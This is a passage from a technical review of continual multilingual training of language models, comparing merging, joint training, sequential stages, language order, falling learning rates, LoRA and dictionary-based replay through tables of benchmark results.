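| PAWS-X, Galician | 63.6 | 67.4 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 65.2 |
| PAWS-X, old | 65.9 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 64.9 |
| XStoryCloze, Swahili | 55.9 | 62.1 | 58.4 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| XStoryCloze, Galician | 64.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 67.9 | 66.5 |
| XStoryCloze, old | 71.1 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| XCOPA, Swahili | 55.0 | 63.4 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| XCOPA, Galician | 57.6 | 60.8 | 61.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
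| XCOPA, old | 74.7 | 70.8 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 72.6 |

Joint training improved the new languages the most. Averaged over the four tests, Swahili rose by 4.0 points and Galician by 5.2, compared with 0.9 and 3.2 for merging. The merged model lost slightly less in the old languages (1.5 points against 2.1), mostly because of XCOPA. Averaging the copies halves the change from training on each language, which probably explains why the merged model learned so little Swahili. On XStoryCloze, a model trained only on Swahili scored 63.7 in that language, while the merged model scored 56.5, barely above the original.

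The merged model's PAWS-X scores in the table come from the paper's appendix, because the main text gives different scores that look like a copying error. In the main text, five of the six language scores and the average are identical to the original model's, and the sixth, 67.3 for German, is the merged model's English score in the appendix. The main-text average (64.7) puts merging ahead of joint training (64.1), while the appendix average (63.5) puts it behind. Owodunni and Kumar say that merging matches or even surpasses joint training. With the appendix figures, merging's average over all languages is higher than joint training's only on XCOPA, about equal on XNLI and lower on the other two tests.

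Other comparisons also favour joint training. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, taught a 3.35-billion-parameter model to reason in the language of the user's question. Mixing all the training data balanced accuracy and use of the right language better than training in sequence or merging. Valero and colleagues merged models for several Iberian languages into one. The combined model's scores were more even across languages but usually lower than those of a merge made for a single language. The main argument for merging is its lower cost, which *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) examines for companies that maintain models in many languages. If the text for one language changes, the developer can retrain that language's copy and merge again.

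### The second stage can do more damage than the first

Training in series worked as well as it did only because Owodunni and Kumar discarded half of the second change. They also tested other values of $\lambda'$ for Galician followed by Swahili. These are the XNLI scores:

| Share of the Swahili change kept | Swahili | Galician | Old languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| 0.3 | 40.9 | 54.3 | 49.8 |
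| 0.5 | 43.9 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| 0.7 | 46.3 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| 1 | 45.3 | 37.2 | 43.3 |

Keeping the whole change left Galician ten points below its score in the original model. Keeping half of it preserved 86% of the gain in Swahili and caused only 12% of the loss in Galician. Keeping 30% gave a better average over all languages than keeping half on each of the four tests, but lower Swahili scores on three of them.

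These results also show what the Swahili training does to the old languages when it starts from a model that has already changed once. The table compares that loss with the loss from training the original model on Swahili, keeping the whole change in both cases:

| Test | Starting from the original model | Starting from the Galician model |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI | −1.8 | −6.4 |
| PAWS-X | −0.3 | −6.0 |
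| XStoryCloze | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| XCOPA | −5.8 | −7.0 |

The second stage did more damage on every test, and the model learned no more Swahili. It scored 45.3% on XNLI in Swahili from either starting point. Owodunni and Kumar don't discuss this comparison, and the cause is unknown. Each figure seems to come from one run, and the batch size may have differed between the stages. A shortage of spare capacity could also explain the pattern.

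*Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a model that handles text and images. Training a LoRA correction on images did not harm the base model's text output. When the same correction had first been trained on text, the same image training made the model output only whitespace. Another round of text training restored its writing, so the knowledge was probably still there. A developer who has found a safe training recipe for the first language therefore needs to rerun all the tests after adding the second language.

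### Whether the order matters

In the LayRA experiments, Swahili and Galician each scored higher on three of the four tests when added second rather than first. The order changed scores on the old languages by less than a point, which is too little to interpret from single runs.

Gogoulou, Lesort and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning Under Language Shift*, tested order more thoroughly. They trained small models from scratch on English, then on Danish, Icelandic and Norwegian in every possible order, with about 74 billion tokens per language and no replay. For the 126-million-parameter model, the final loss on English depended almost entirely on which language came last:

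| Last language | English loss after one to three added languages | English loss of a model trained on that language alone |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 3.16 to 3.20 | 3.34 |
| Norwegian | 3.35 to 3.41 | 3.50 |
| Icelandic | 4.31 to 4.43 | 4.60 |

Losses in English did not accumulate from stage to stage. This may be because little of the original English training survived even one stage, as the right-hand column suggests. Most of the remaining English ability could have come from stray English in the last corpus. A language identifier classed 3.2% of the Norwegian documents, 1.3% of the Danish ones and 0.5% of the Icelandic ones as English. Gogoulou and colleagues conclude that this contamination, together with similarity in syntax, best explains the pattern. Stray English acts as accidental replay, so filtering it out of the new text may remove some protection against forgetting.

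The English figures call for some caution because the model trained only on English had a loss of 3.45, worse than the model trained only on Danish, and 1.3% of stray English hardly seems enough to explain that. Models with up to 1.3 billion parameters showed the same pattern of forgetting. But each stage used as much text as the original training, whereas someone adding Swahili to Llama 3.1 uses a tiny fraction of the amount it was originally trained on.

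Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less, but Better*, used an amount of text closer to that of a typical language addition, with 2 billion tokens per language. They started from Qwen 1.5 1.8B and built on Zhou and colleagues' method of adding experts and a router to a frozen model. Their version, LayerMoE, puts fewer new experts in layers where the languages produce similar vectors. In the layers where old and new languages are most alike, a small classifier sends tokens from old languages straight to the original network. They added Greek, Hungarian and Turkish as one group and Bengali, Hindi and Nepali as another. The scores average four tests:

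| Training | English, Chinese, Spanish | Greek group | Bengali group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.5 | 28.9 | 27.4 |
| All six together | 45.6 | 34.7 | 29.9 |
| Greek group first | 46.1 | 34.6 | 30.3 |
| Bengali group first | 46.3 | 33.8 | 29.8 |

Training in series did about as well as joint training but added twice as many weights. Order mattered more with Zhou and colleagues' original method, where the Bengali group scored 30.3 when it came second and 28.4 when it came first. Like the original method, LayerMoE needs some text in the old languages, though the developer already has text for the languages it added earlier. LayerMoE also makes the model much larger, since the two expansions add 3.2 billion weights to the original 1.8 billion.

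There is no reliable rule for choosing the order in which to add languages. *Cross-lingual Lifelong Learning* (2022) trained a model on six languages in two opposite orders, and one simple baseline had a forgetting score of 2.97 in one order and 2.32 in the other. In a test with 40 languages, Winata and colleagues found that grouping related languages together did no better than a random order.

### Dozens of languages in a row

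Winata, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Massively Multilingual Continual Learning*, ran some of the first experiments on long sequences. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual model that labels text instead of writing it, on up to 51 languages in turn. Their remedy lowers the learning rate before each new language:

$$\text{lr}_t = \max(\text{lr}_{\min},\ \gamma\,\text{lr}_{t-1})$$

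where $\gamma$ is below 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.8 and the first language trains at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, the fifth trains at about $2 \times 10^{-5}$. The table shows the average change in a language's score between the end of its own training and the end of the sequence. The task was finding names in text in 40 languages:

| Method | Usual learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | −16.9 | −4.2 |
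| Elastic weight consolidation | −16.8 | −4.5 |
| A-GEM | −11.9 | −3.6 |
| Replay | −10.8 | −3.8 |

A-GEM constrains updates so that they don't raise the loss on stored examples. Replay may look weak here because the model revisited only 100 stored examples every 5,000 steps. Training on 30 languages together before adding languages one at a time made the model more robust, but its scores still dropped sharply after the first addition.

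The falling learning rate adds little computation and needs no old data. However, the table covers only forgetting, and a rate that keeps falling may leave later languages poorly learned. That risk is greater when the model trains on raw text in a language it hardly knows, as Elhady and colleagues found when they lowered the rate for Basque.

Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, trained the same kind of model on 52 languages. The task was to pick out details such as times and places in spoken commands:

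| Training | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| All languages together | 75.0 |
| A separate model for each language | 73.0 |
| A separate LoRA for each language | 72.1 to 73.2 |
| One model in series | 66.2 |
| One shared LoRA in series | 60.2 to 61.3 |

Sharing one LoRA across the sequence of languages was the worst choice, and raising its rank from 32 to 256 didn't help. It also caused more forgetting than training all the model's weights, even at a tenth of the learning rate. Separate LoRAs avoid interference, but the system has to pick the right one for each request, and at rank 32 the 52 LoRAs together have as many weights as the model itself.

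A speech experiment gave a similar result with only two languages. *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) trained a small model on Nafsan and then on Lelepa, both spoken in Vanuatu. Full training kept the word error rate at 45.7% on Nafsan, but the rate on Lelepa was still 83.7%. LoRA and two variants learned Lelepa better but forgot Nafsan severely. Any protection LoRA gives in a single run doesn't seem to last when the same correction is trained further.

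Khelli and colleagues also found that training on Chinese or Japanese harmed previously learned languages the most, although Chinese helped Japanese. Languages in non-Latin scripts were generally more likely to be forgotten. German seemed to help the others, but this may only reflect its place in the sequences.

Both of these long sequences used labelled examples and a model with 278 million weights that can't generate text. The five-language sequence in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment* used raw text, but had all of the original data available for replay. None of these experiments took a released multilingual model through more than two stages of continued pretraining, so a developer planning a third or fourth addition has little direct evidence to use.

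### Replaying the languages added earlier

K, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models*, replay earlier languages without storing any of their text. They freeze XLM-R and train two kinds of adapter, one for each language and one shared adapter for replay. Every tenth batch is a replay batch:

1. Take labelled examples in English.
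2. Choose one of the languages added so far, including the current one.
3. Replace half of the words with their translations from a bilingual dictionary, choosing words of one type first, such as adjectives or nouns.
4. Train only the replay adapter on the result.

Replacing the nouns with Spanish ones might turn "Book a table for my brother" into "Book a mesa for my hermano". The method therefore needs labelled English data for the task, a dictionary for each language and software that identifies parts of speech.

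These are the average accuracies on a test of recognising what a user wants, for three of the five sequences, all of which began with English:

| Languages added | No replay | Random words replaced | Adjectives replaced first | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, then Spanish | 84.6 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 92.4 |
| Spanish, then French | 75.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 92.4 |
| Hindi, then Bengali | 91.7 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 92.2 |

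Swapping the order of French and Spanish changed the result by nine points without replay, but made almost no difference with it. Some apparent effects of order may therefore be forgetting that replay can prevent. Choosing words by type added only about 0.2 points on average over choosing them at random.

The evidence for the method as a whole is mixed. Elastic weight consolidation scored higher than the method in three of the five sequences on this test. It did much worse on a question-answering test, but it also scored below training with no protection there, so it may have been badly tuned. When K and colleagues tried their method on a version of Llama 2 cut down to 12 layers, replay raised the average only from 66.9 to 67.4, whether or not it took word type into account.

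A developer who has been adding languages through continued pretraining can replay the real text, so they don't need the dictionary. If they also keep the released weights, they can compare a replay run with joint training from the start, and stop adding languages one at a time if the old languages begin to fall behind.
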